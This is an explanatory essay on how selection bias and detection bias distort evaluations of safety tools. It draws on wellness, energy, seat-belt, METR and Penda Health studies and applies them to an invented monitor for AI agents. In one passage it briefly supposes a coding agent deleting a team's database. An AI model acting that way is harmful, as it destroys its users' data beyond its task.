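The reanalysis suggests that some men stopped taking their capsules because they were getting sicker. According to the Catalog of Bias' *Adherence bias*, David Sackett had described a similar problem in 1979, observing that high-risk heart patients are the ones who quit exercise programmes. A software team that is falling behind may likewise stop reading alerts shortly before a serious incident, so its low use of the tool would be a result of falling behind. To adjust for this, an analyst would need records of staffing and workload throughout the period, because a description of each team at the start would miss the change.

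### One set of data, two answers

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports a trial at the University of Illinois that measured the bias directly. The trial enrolled 4,834 employees and offered a wellness programme to 3,300 of them, chosen at random. The programme consisted of a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and activities such as classes, with paid time off to attend and cash rewards. About 56% of those offered it completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

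The researchers then estimated the programme's effect on medical spending in two ways. The first, typical of earlier research, compared participants with non-participants among the 3,300 employees who were offered the programme. The second compared all 3,300 with the 1,534 employees who were not offered it. Because only some of the 3,300 took part, this difference understates the effect of participating, so the researchers in essence divided it by the share who participated.

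| Comparison | Estimated effect on monthly medical spending, no adjustment | With adjustment for many characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and non-participants | −$137 | −$104 |
| Randomly assigned groups | +$18 | +$52 |

The trial's estimate of +$52 is imprecise, with a standard error of $59, so the programme may have raised spending, lowered it somewhat or had no effect. But a saving of $104 lies outside the trial's 99% confidence interval. The apparent saving probably arose because participants were already spending $115 a month less than non-participants before the programme began. Adjusting for detailed data on each employee removed only about a quarter of the apparent saving.

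Participants had taken slightly more sick leave than non-participants, and so did not look better on every measure. They were also less likely to work over 50 hours a week, so spare time may have mattered as well as good health. Volunteer software teams could have a similar mixture of traits, and an analyst who measures only one trait could misjudge the direction of the bias.

Selection into participation also does not explain every problem with earlier research on wellness programmes. The Illinois confidence intervals exclude 84% of 112 earlier estimates of effects on medical spending and absence from work. They also exclude 21 of the 22 estimates that came from randomised trials, and Jones and colleagues suggest that selective publication may be one reason. The Illinois trial enrolled only 39% of the employees it invited, so its estimates apply to people willing to join a study.

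### How a recommendation changes who adopts

The healthy-adopter effect can grow or shrink over time. Oster (2019), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, followed users of vitamin E supplements through two changes in medical opinion. Consumption rose after two widely reported studies in 1993 linked the vitamin to less heart disease. It fell after a 2004 analysis combining randomised trials suggested that high doses might increase mortality.

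| Period | How much less likely users were to smoke | Apparent reduction in users' risk of dying within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1993 | 0.7 percentage points | About 10% |
| 1993 to 2004 | 4 percentage points | 25–30% |
| After 2004 | 1.6 percentage points | About 10% |

The mortality figures come from a long-running survey of female nurses in the US. The good news probably attracted people who already looked after their health, since the vitamin is unlikely to have become far more protective in 1993 and then lost the extra benefit in 2004. Adjusting for smoking, existing illnesses and other characteristics made little difference to the pattern. Oster assumes that the vitamin has the same effect on everyone, and acknowledges that some of the change could be real if it helped health-conscious people more.

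This creates a feedback loop. If a study finds a benefit by chance, careful people take up the treatment, and their good health makes the next observational study appear to confirm the benefit. In an earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Feedback* (2018), Oster used a simple model to show that the shift should be strongest when few people have adopted the behaviour, because many careful people have not yet started. It should weaken if the recommendation persuades nearly everyone.

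The model predicts the largest shift for AI safety tools with few users. If a regulator recommended the invented tool because of the first 100 teams' results, the next teams to install it might be those that follow every recommendation. The gap between users' and non-users' incident rates could then widen without any change in the tool. A second round of good results would only weakly confirm the first, because the first results would have influenced which teams were in the second round.

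### When riskier organisations join

Organisations with poor records sometimes have more reason to join a safety programme than those with good ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade association, created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices for safety and the environment. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

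*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using toxic emissions reported to the US government. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this because such firms could learn more from other members and needed more protection from public criticism. However, the trade association required all its members to take part in Responsible Care, so some firms may have chosen to join the association rather than the program itself.

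Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt that the programme sped up improvement than to believe that it slowed it down.

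The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after chart of members alone could have made Responsible Care look successful. Comparing members with non-members guards against that mistake, but the programme may have affected non-members too. They began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards them.

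### Adoption after an incident

Teams that adopt a tool because their work is dangerous can make the tool look harmful, as the volunteers with a baseline of 14 did. If a team instead installs a tool after one unusually bad quarter, a before-and-after comparison can make the tool look helpful, because incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

Suppose all 1,000 teams have the same underlying average of 2 serious incidents a quarter, and the incidents occur independently at random. In a given quarter, about 143 teams will have 4 or more by chance. Those teams install a tool that does nothing, and the others carry on as before.

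| Teams | Average incidents in the first quarter | In the next quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 that installed the tool | 4.53 | 2.00 | −56% |
| 857 that did not | 1.58 | 2.00 | +27% |
| All 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

The 143 teams had bad luck in the first quarter and average luck in the second, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. It makes the useless tool appear to prevent more than half of all incidents. Comparing the two groups' changes, a common way to allow for general trends, makes the error worse. On average, the users had 2.53 fewer incidents and the non-users 0.42 more, so the tool would appear to prevent 2.95.

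Real teams also differ in lasting ways, so their rates usually fall only part of the way back. A standard approximation is:

expected later rate = average of all teams + r × (recorded rate − average of all teams)

Here r is the correlation between teams' rates in the two periods. It is 0 if the differences between teams are due entirely to luck, as in the table, and 1 if they persist completely. If r is 0.5, teams that recorded 4.5 incidents in one quarter should average 2 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.25 in the next, a fall of 28% even if the tool does nothing.

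King and Lenox found that firms that did poorly on emissions in one year tended to improve faster in the next. They noted that this could be random fluctuation, since a firm with an accidental release one year will probably look better the year after. But managers may also have been under pressure to improve, or may have had easy improvements available that cleaner firms had already made. Similarly, an AI team whose agent deletes a database might restrict the agent's permissions in the same week that it installs a monitor. Incidents could then fall because of the new restrictions, even if the monitor had no effect.

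An analyst can reduce the error by measuring the baseline over a longer period and leaving out the quarter that prompted the team to act. The analyst can also compare adopters with teams that had an equally bad quarter but did not install the tool. In the example, those teams would also return to 2 incidents, and the apparent benefit would disappear.

### More monitoring, more recorded incidents

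The calculations so far assume that every incident reaches the log. Detection bias arises when one group looks for incidents more thoroughly than another. Safety tools are especially prone to it because many of them work by finding errors, so installing one can change both the number of incidents and the share that anyone notices:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

A team that has 10 serious incidents per 1,000 tasks and notices 30% of them logs 3. If it installs a monitor that prevents 4 of the 10 and helps staff notice 80% of the remaining 6, it logs 4.8. Recorded incidents rise by 60% even though actual incidents fall by 40%. This happens whenever the share of incidents noticed grows by a larger factor than the number of incidents shrinks.

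The error can also make a tool look better than it is. If staff trust a monitor so much that they stop checking the agent's work themselves, they may never log the incidents it misses. The number of logged incidents would then fall even if the monitor prevented none.

Differences in detection also complicate the healthy-adopter effect. A careful team may have recorded minor leaks and failed commands for years, while a careless one recorded only disasters. The careful team could then have the worse record when it adopts the tool, even though its work is safer. King and Lenox raised this possibility for Responsible Care, whose members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more cautiously or accurately. To limit the problem, King and Lenox counted only chemicals that had been on the government's list throughout the period, but firms still reported their own emissions.

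### What a common measure would fix

Looking for incidents in the same way among users and non-users corrects for detection bias. An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of tasks from every team by the same method, without knowing which teams had the tool. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King observes that the more successful voluntary programmes often use third parties to check that members comply.

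The reviewer doesn't have to find every incident to measure the relative reduction correctly. If the reviewer catches half of all incidents wherever they look, the team in the last example would go from 5 recorded incidents to 3, which is the correct reduction of 40%. The absolute reduction would appear to be 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks when it is really 4, so a planner would also need an estimate of how many incidents the reviewer misses.

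A shared definition of an incident is not enough to make two groups' records comparable. US rules required members and non-members above the same size to report emissions of the same chemicals, but the two groups could still differ in how carefully they measured them. The Illinois researchers had a more independent source for medical spending because they could use insurance claims for employees in both groups, whether or not those employees took part in the programme.

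Another option is to run the tool in shadow mode for the comparison group, logging its output without showing it to staff, as at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. The same tool then detects errors in both groups. But if success is measured by the tool's own alerts, errors that it cannot detect are not counted in either group. Staff who see the alerts will correct the errors that it can detect, so the measure will tend to exaggerate the share of all errors that the tool prevents. A separate review of sampled cases avoids this.

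Using the same measure for both groups does not make them alike, so even a perfect review would reflect the volunteers' lower baseline risk. The review would be more informative if it began well before anyone installed the tool, because the analyst could then see that difference, along with any bad quarter that had prompted a team to sign up.

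## Why the tool may do more or less for volunteers than for others

In the invented case, the tool prevents 2 serious incidents per 1,000 tasks in the volunteer teams and would prevent 2.5 in the others. Volunteers gain less than other teams would here, but they could gain more in other cases, depending largely on why teams adopt the tool.

### Adopting when the benefit exceeds the cost

In 1951, the economist A. D. Roy asked whether the best hunters in a community would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. Economists have since extended his reasoning to any choice about taking up a treatment or programme, and they call the result the generalised Roy model. For a safety tool, the model's rule is that a team adopts if

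expected value of (Y₀ − Y₁) ≥ C

As before, Y₀ and Y₁ are the team's incident rates without and with the tool, so the left-hand side is the number of incidents the team expects the tool to prevent. C is the cost of using the tool, including staff time and annoyance, converted into incidents so the two sides are comparable. *Roy Models of Policy* (Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil, 2023) writes the rule as Y₁ − Y₀ − C ≥ 0, which suits outcomes people want more of, such as earnings.

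Suppose 1,000 teams fall into five equal groups, and the tool would prevent 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks, depending on the group. Every team knows its own figure, and using the tool is as much of a burden to each team as 2.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks. Only the 400 teams that would avoid 3 or 4 incidents adopt it. Their average gain is 3.5, but the average over all 1,000 teams would be 2, so the adopters' result overstates the population effect by 75%. This is called selection on gains, because adoption depends on how much a team stands to benefit.

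If a simpler version of the tool then cuts the cost to 1.5, the 200 teams that would gain 2 also adopt it, and the adopters' average gain falls to 3. The tool appears to get worse as it spreads, even though each team gains as much from it as before.

The pattern can reverse if using the tool is a greater burden for some teams than for others. In the original invented case, the volunteers gain less than the others would, and the same rule can explain why they are the ones who adopt. If the burden on a volunteer team is equivalent to 1.5 incidents, the tool is worth using to prevent 2. If the burden on an overstretched team is equivalent to 3 incidents, because nobody has time to read the alerts, the tool isn't worth using even to prevent 2.5. Heckman (2023), in *Normal Gen Roy Model*, sets out the general condition. The people who join last gain the most if the burden rises steeply enough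 with the gains, which in this case means by the equivalent of more than one incident for each extra incident prevented.

Selection on gains also requires teams to know something about their gains, or to choose for other reasons related to them. Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2016) note in *From LATE to MTE* that the average effects on adopters, non-adopters and everyone would be the same if people did not know their own returns or did not act on them. A team that installs the tool because its manager met the vendor at a conference may be a fair guide to how much other teams would gain.

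### What a lottery among volunteers leaves in place

Suppose the vendor randomly gives the tool to 200 of the 400 adopters in the five-group example and makes the other 200 wait. Random assignment removes differences in baseline risk between the two groups, and the trial correctly shows that the tool prevents about 3.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks for these teams.

However, all 400 teams are on the same side of the inequality, so the trial includes none that would gain 0, 1 or 2. Its data therefore don't show that such teams exist. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the estimate of 3.5 more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.

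Holding the lottery among all 1,000 teams does not solve the problem if the winners can decline the tool. Suppose 500 teams are offered the tool and 40% accept. Incidents fall by an average of 1.4 per 1,000 tasks across the 500 (0.4 × 3.5). Dividing by the share that accepted, as the Illinois wellness researchers essentially did, gives 3.5 again. Heckman and colleagues make the same point about the US draft lottery, which economists have used to study the effects of military service. When people act on what they know about their own gains, a lottery that only influences their choice does not generally show the average effect on everyone.

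### Opower's first ten sites and the next 101

Whole organisations can select themselves in the same way. Site selection bias arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a programme are those where it works unusually well or badly. Sound trials of the same programme at many sites are needed to detect this bias, but they are rare. When researchers approached 200 US job training sites about running randomised trials, only 16 eventually agreed. Economists suspected that these 16 were unusual. But the trials averaged only 270 people per site, too few to show even whether training worked better in some places than in others.

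*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses far better data, from the US company Opower. Electricity utilities paid Opower to send households a two-page Home Energy Report, which compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Only about 0.6% of the households that were sent reports opted out in the first year, so almost all the selection came from the utilities.

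Allcott had records for 508,000 households at the first ten sites, including their electricity use, income, type of heating and size of home. He used these records to predict the average effect at the other 101 sites, adjusting in two ways for differences between the households there and those at the first ten.

| Sites | Average reduction in electricity use in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten, measured | 1.7% |
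| Next 101, predicted from the first ten | 1.7% or 1.9%, depending on the method |
| Next 101, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.41 percentage points (about a third of the true effect) and 0.66 percentage points (about half). In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The household records did little to improve the predictions. Homes with electric heating had responded more strongly at the early sites, and they were more common at the later sites (36% of homes, compared with 12%), so one method raised its prediction when it should have lowered it. Across individual sites, the predicted effects were uncorrelated with the actual ones.

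Consistent early results did not prevent the error either. Each of the first 11 sites cut electricity use by at least 1.34%, after an adjustment for how often households received reports, and journalists reported consistent savings of around 2%. But 67 of the next 100 sites fell below 1.34%, and the 46 that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05%. The ten utilities that ran the early trials had all chosen to go first, but ten successful trials in different parts of the country would still persuade many planners.

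Allcott compared percentages because they carried over from site to site better than absolute savings. Relative to its average, the effect varied 57% more across sites when he measured it in units of electricity than as a percentage. A planner in the invented case must also choose between percentages and absolute amounts, and would need results from many sites to decide which carries over better.

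### Why the early sites did better

Part of the decline happened within individual utilities. Many began with the customers who used the most electricity, because they had the most to save, and later extended the programme to others. On average, the effect was 0.09 percentage points smaller in each new trial at a utility than in the one before, and differences in electricity use accounted for much of that fall. Starting with heavy users is sensible when money is short, but the first result is then a misleading forecast for customers as a whole.

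The utilities that joined early also differed from those that joined later. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents were more likely to adopt the programme, and people there responded to it more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until other utilities had good results and governments had tightened conservation rules. The reports had smaller effects on their customers, perhaps because those customers paid less attention to letters from the company.

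Little of this selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's president told Allcott that at first neither the company nor its clients knew much about whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities, starting with people they knew, to sign up the first ten. Selection on gains can therefore arise even if nobody knows in advance how large the gains will be, provided that the same trait affects both adoption and results.

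An effect modifier is a characteristic that changes how much a programme helps. If a characteristic makes adoption more likely, adopters' results will overstate the population effect when it also makes the effect larger, as environmental concern did, and understate it when it makes the effect smaller. Utility size may have led to understatement in Opower's case. Large utilities were more likely to join, but they tend to serve cities, where people are less likely to know their neighbours and may care less about being compared with them.

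How seriously a company takes security could be a similar effect modifier for an oversight tool for coding agents. A company that takes security seriously may buy the tool sooner and follow up its alerts more thoroughly. It would then get better results than a company that installs the same tool later under pressure from a customer.

The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites. He concluded that even 111 trials might not give an unbiased forecast for all 882 large US utilities. But he rejected replacing randomised trials with cheaper studies at more typical sites. In the Opower data, randomised results from other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself.

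### Developers who would not work without AI

A utility that joined Opower's programme got something it wanted, but a trial can also require participants to give up something they want, and then the most enthusiastic people stay away. METR, which evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to repeat a trial of AI coding tools. It measured how long programming took, so the results concern productivity rather than safety.

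*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

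This result shows that the benefit people expect, which drives their choices in the Roy model, can differ from the benefit they get. These developers would have chosen to use AI because they expected a gain they were not getting. An early adopter's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the tool works especially well for that adopter.

Becker and colleagues also foresaw that developers who relied heavily on AI might refuse to join the trial, since they would have to work without it on half of their tasks. One participant said afterward that this would probably keep them from joining a future trial.

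METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 and had data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks by February 2026. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. By then many programmers used AI agents that could carry out whole tasks, and a growing share said they did not want to do half their work without them. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

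| Developers | Estimated change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are consistent with no speedup. METR still thinks the estimates probably understate how much AI helped, because the missing developers and tasks were those with the highest expected gains.

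The Roy model can also describe the decision to join this trial. A developer joins if the pay makes up for the expected loss from doing half the tasks without AI. Developers who expect more help from AI therefore need higher pay to join. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some developers who would have accepted the old rate. METR believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

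METR assumes that the developers and tasks with the highest expected gains also had the highest actual gains. The first trial gives a reason to doubt this, since the developers' forecasts got even the direction of the average effect wrong. But people can be too optimistic about every task and still be right about which ones suit AI best.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, offers some support for METR's assumption. TFD estimated an overall speedup of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then supposed that half the data were missing and that the missing cases resembled the highest gains in the sample, which raised the estimated speedup to 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to produce a high figure and did not calculate the uncertainty,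 so the 20% only illustrates how much selection could matter.

The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

Evidence that does not require anyone to give up AI has different weaknesses. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such impressions had been before. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code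 per day as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

A safety trial could fail in the same way as METR's second trial. Teams that depend on a monitor may refuse to switch it off for half of their tasks, which would leave only teams that can do without it. The trial would then tend to understate how much the monitor helps its users, and the error would grow as the monitor improved. A trial of a tool that nobody has used yet is less likely to have this problem, because the group without the tool doesn't have to give up anything it already has.

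### The riskiest drivers buckle up last

People who would benefit most from a protective measure sometimes avoid it even though they wouldn't have to give anything up. Before US states began requiring drivers to wear seat belts in the 1980s, about 14% did. Evans's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) compiles seven comparisons of belted and unbelted drivers, four of which matched photographs of drivers on Michigan roads to their official records. Unbelted drivers' rates of crashes and traffic violations were 28% to 86% higher than those of belted drivers, with an average difference of 53%.

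Evans used the term selective recruitment for what happens when belt use grows from a low level: the drivers who start wearing belts are safer than average, and the most dangerous ones hold out. In his calculation, a belt reduces any driver's risk of death by 41%. If all drivers crashed equally often, the share of driver deaths prevented would therefore be 41% of the share of drivers wearing belts. Evans instead assumed that crash risk rises smoothly from the driver most willing to wear a belt to the least willing, which gives

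F = E × u × (1 + k × u²) / (1 + k)

F is the share of deaths prevented compared with no belt use, E is 0.41, and u is the share of drivers who wear belts. The constant k is about 0.47, which makes the formula reproduce the 53% gap in crash rates when 14% of drivers wear belts. If k were 0, all drivers would have the same crash risk.

| Share of drivers wearing belts | Deaths prevented if all drivers had the same crash risk | Deaths prevented with selective recruitment |
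|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| 90% | 36.9% | 34.7% |
| 100% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

By this formula, the first tenth of drivers to wear belts reduce deaths by 2.8 percentage points and the last tenth by 6.3. A planner who saw a 3.9% reduction from the first 14% of drivers and scaled it up in proportion would forecast a 28% reduction for universal use, well short of 41%.

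The curve is based on one observed gap in crash rates and an assumed shape, although Evans reports that other plausible shapes give similar results. Evans (1987), in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*, also described the effects of selective recruitment as relatively small, never exceeding 5.3% in either direction. That limit probably means a share of all driver deaths, since the two columns above differ by at most about 5 points. But when few drivers wear belts, even a small share of all deaths can be large compared with the number of deaths that belts prevent. At 14% use, ignoring selective recruitment makes the estimate of deaths prevented almost 50% too high.

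The error changes direction when use is already high. By Evans's formula, raising use from half of drivers to all of them would prevent 30% of the remaining deaths, because the drivers who adopt last are the most dangerous. If crash risks were equal, it would prevent 26%.

In this model, the belt has the same relative effect, 41%, for every driver. Early wearers' results give the right percentage but understate the absolute benefit, because early wearers have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. In terms of the Roy model, reckless drivers have the most to gain but may dislike belts more or underestimate their own danger. Similarly, a software team that has never checked its agents' work may not know how much a monitor would find.

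### Few errors left to prevent

A ceiling effect occurs when people or organisations already do so well that a treatment has little room to improve their results. Safe drivers gain less from seat belts partly because they have fewer deaths to avoid, and a careful software team is in a similar position. In the invented case, the volunteers have 4 serious incidents per 1,000 tasks and the other teams have 10, so a tool can prevent at most 4 per 1,000 for the volunteers and 10 for the others.

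The relative effect can shrink too if the tool catches the same errors that a careful team already catches. Suppose agents in every team make 20 dangerous errors per 1,000 tasks, 10 obvious and 10 subtle, and the tool catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones.

| Teams | Errors their own reviewers catch | Incidents without the tool | Incidents with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 volunteers | 10 obvious, 6 subtle | 4 | 4 |
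| 900 others | 5 obvious, 5 subtle | 10 | 5 |

A perfect trial among the volunteers would show that the tool prevents no incidents, even though it would prevent 4.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks across all 1,000 teams. The volunteers might still adopt it, because they cannot know in advance that it would only repeat their reviewers' work.

Allcott suggests that organisations willing to test new programmes may already run many good ones, which would leave less for a new one to improve. Among microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor borrowers, he found that those that had taken part in randomised trials made smaller loans and appeared to have less risk of default. A measure to reduce defaults might therefore do more for lenders that had not taken part. High initial quality may likewise have limited what an AI tool could add at Penda Health, the chain of Kenyan clinics.

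The developers in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One said AI could not outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code. Becker and colleagues cautioned that they had too little data to be sure of such differences within the trial, but earlier studies had also tended to find larger gains from AI among less experienced workers.

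However, good teams do not always gain less. Cornelissen and colleagues give two opposite reasons why a treatment may help some people more than others. A college can do most for students who started behind, by bringing everyone to the same level, or for those who started ahead, by rewarding the ability to learn. A tool that automatically blocks a dangerous command resembles the first kind of college because it needs no skill from the team, while one that produces a long report for an engineer to interpret is closer to the second.

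A tool that depends on skilled staff could do well among volunteers and badly elsewhere. Something similar happened in surgery in the 1990s, when two large trials tested an operation to treat hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. The trials included only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott cites later research that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

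### Which way the error runs

Several of these conditions can hold at once and partly cancel out. A careful team, for example, may have few errors left to prevent but be unusually good at acting on alerts. The table therefore gives the direction of each condition's effect on its own.

| Condition | Volunteers' result compared with the population effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teams can judge their own gains, and the tool costs them all about the same to use | Overstates | The five groups of invented teams |
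| A trait makes teams more likely to adopt and also makes the tool work better | Overstates | Environmentally minded areas in the Opower trials |
| The programme starts where there is most to gain | Overstates | Households with high electricity use |
| The tool needs skills that volunteers are more likely to have | Overstates | Carotid artery surgery |
| Those with most to gain face much higher costs or underrate their own risk | Understates | Seat belts, for the absolute effect |
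| Joining the study means giving up a tool that people already value | Understates | METR's second trial, if expected gains reflect actual ones |
| Volunteers already catch most of the errors that the tool would catch | Understates | The invented teams with careful reviewers |
| Adoption has nothing to do with gains, directly or through a shared trait | Neither, apart from chance | Teams that adopt after a manager happens to meet the vendor |

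## The extra help early adopters receive

A new product's first customers often work directly with its developers, who train staff in person and fix faults within days. Later customers may get only a manual and a help desk. If the extra help makes a safety tool work better, early results will overstate how well it will work for later customers, even if the two groups' teams are identical.

Early adopters can receive a lot of help, as staff did at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most of its patients. Two studies in 2025 compared Penda clinicians who had AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions, with colleagues who did not. Penda coached its staff intensively to use the tool in the first study and added no incentives in the second.

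Both studies randomly assigned the tool to some clinicians and not others, so the healthy-adopter effect does not distort the comparison between the two groups. But Penda itself had volunteered, and had helped create the tool.

### A tool fitted to its first user

Penda already had experience with software of this kind, having introduced electronic medical records in 2017 and later added reminders based on fixed rules. The report of the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), states that these reminders, together with other work on quality, raised adherence to clinical guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption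 patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, alongside organised efforts to encourage staff to use it.

The second version, which both studies tested, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model returns a colour. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to open. Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must then acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still reject the advice.

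Penda spent months fitting this system to its clinics. In early tests, the notes went to the model only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them, so Penda moved the check earlier. The tool also produced too many red alerts about missing medical history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed Penda's way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A clinic that bought the finished product would inherit these choices, whether or not they suited its routines.

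### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

The first study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 of the clinics and covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, it ran the tool in shadow mode, which logged the alerts without showing them.

Penda's managers used these data to track the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician responds to a red alert by changing a prescription, the model checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician dismisses the alert and changes nothing, the visit stays red. With shadow mode, Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians who had never seen an alert.

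The rate started at 35–40% in both groups, so having the alerts on screen made little difference at first. Clinicians might have missed the alerts, dismissed them unread or disagreed with them, and the rate alone could not show which. But Penda reviewed a number of the red alerts and found them generally sound.

The rate is a limited measure of safety because it relies on the model's own judgement. A clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note, without treating the patient differently. Korom and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of independent physicians, who found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red and 34% of those where it ended green. But for the choice of diagnostic tests, the colours were not clearly related to the physicians' judgements.

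### Coaching, measurement and comparison with peers

On 1 March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment, meaning organised work to get staff to use an installed tool. Each clinic had a "peer champion", a respected colleague who showed others how to use AI Consult and gave weekly feedback. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Managers also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

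Every clinician with access to the tool received a personal "left in red" rate and was told which tenth of their colleagues it placed them in. Many were surprised by how they compared. Some clinicians had been writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Coaches taught them to write during the visit so that the tool's advice would arrive in time.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, and the other group showed no similar fall. Not everyone responded to the coaching. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest.

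To measure errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians who had it, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Type of error | First month, before active deployment | From 1 March, with active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
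| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The first-month intervals for diagnosis and treatment both include zero, so that month's data are consistent with no effect on either. The later reductions are large in absolute terms because errors were common. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits.

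### How much of the gain came from coaching

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls active deployment "strikingly effective" and names it as one of three reasons for the result, along with a capable model and a design that suited clinicians' work. The study included a group of clinicians without the tool, which makes this more credible than a before-and-after comparison. A change in the weather or in the mix of patients would have affected both groups, but only the group with the tool improved.

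However, other things besides coaching also changed for that group. During the first month, so many clinicians used the tool at once that its answers slowed down, and Penda rewrote the software to return them in under three seconds on average. Red alerts did not appear reliably at first. Penda also stopped alerts that made no sense in its clinics, such as those for missing blood pressure readings in children, which its staff do not routinely take. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% in later weeks. They had also had a month to get used to the system. Any of these changes could have reduced errors without coaching.

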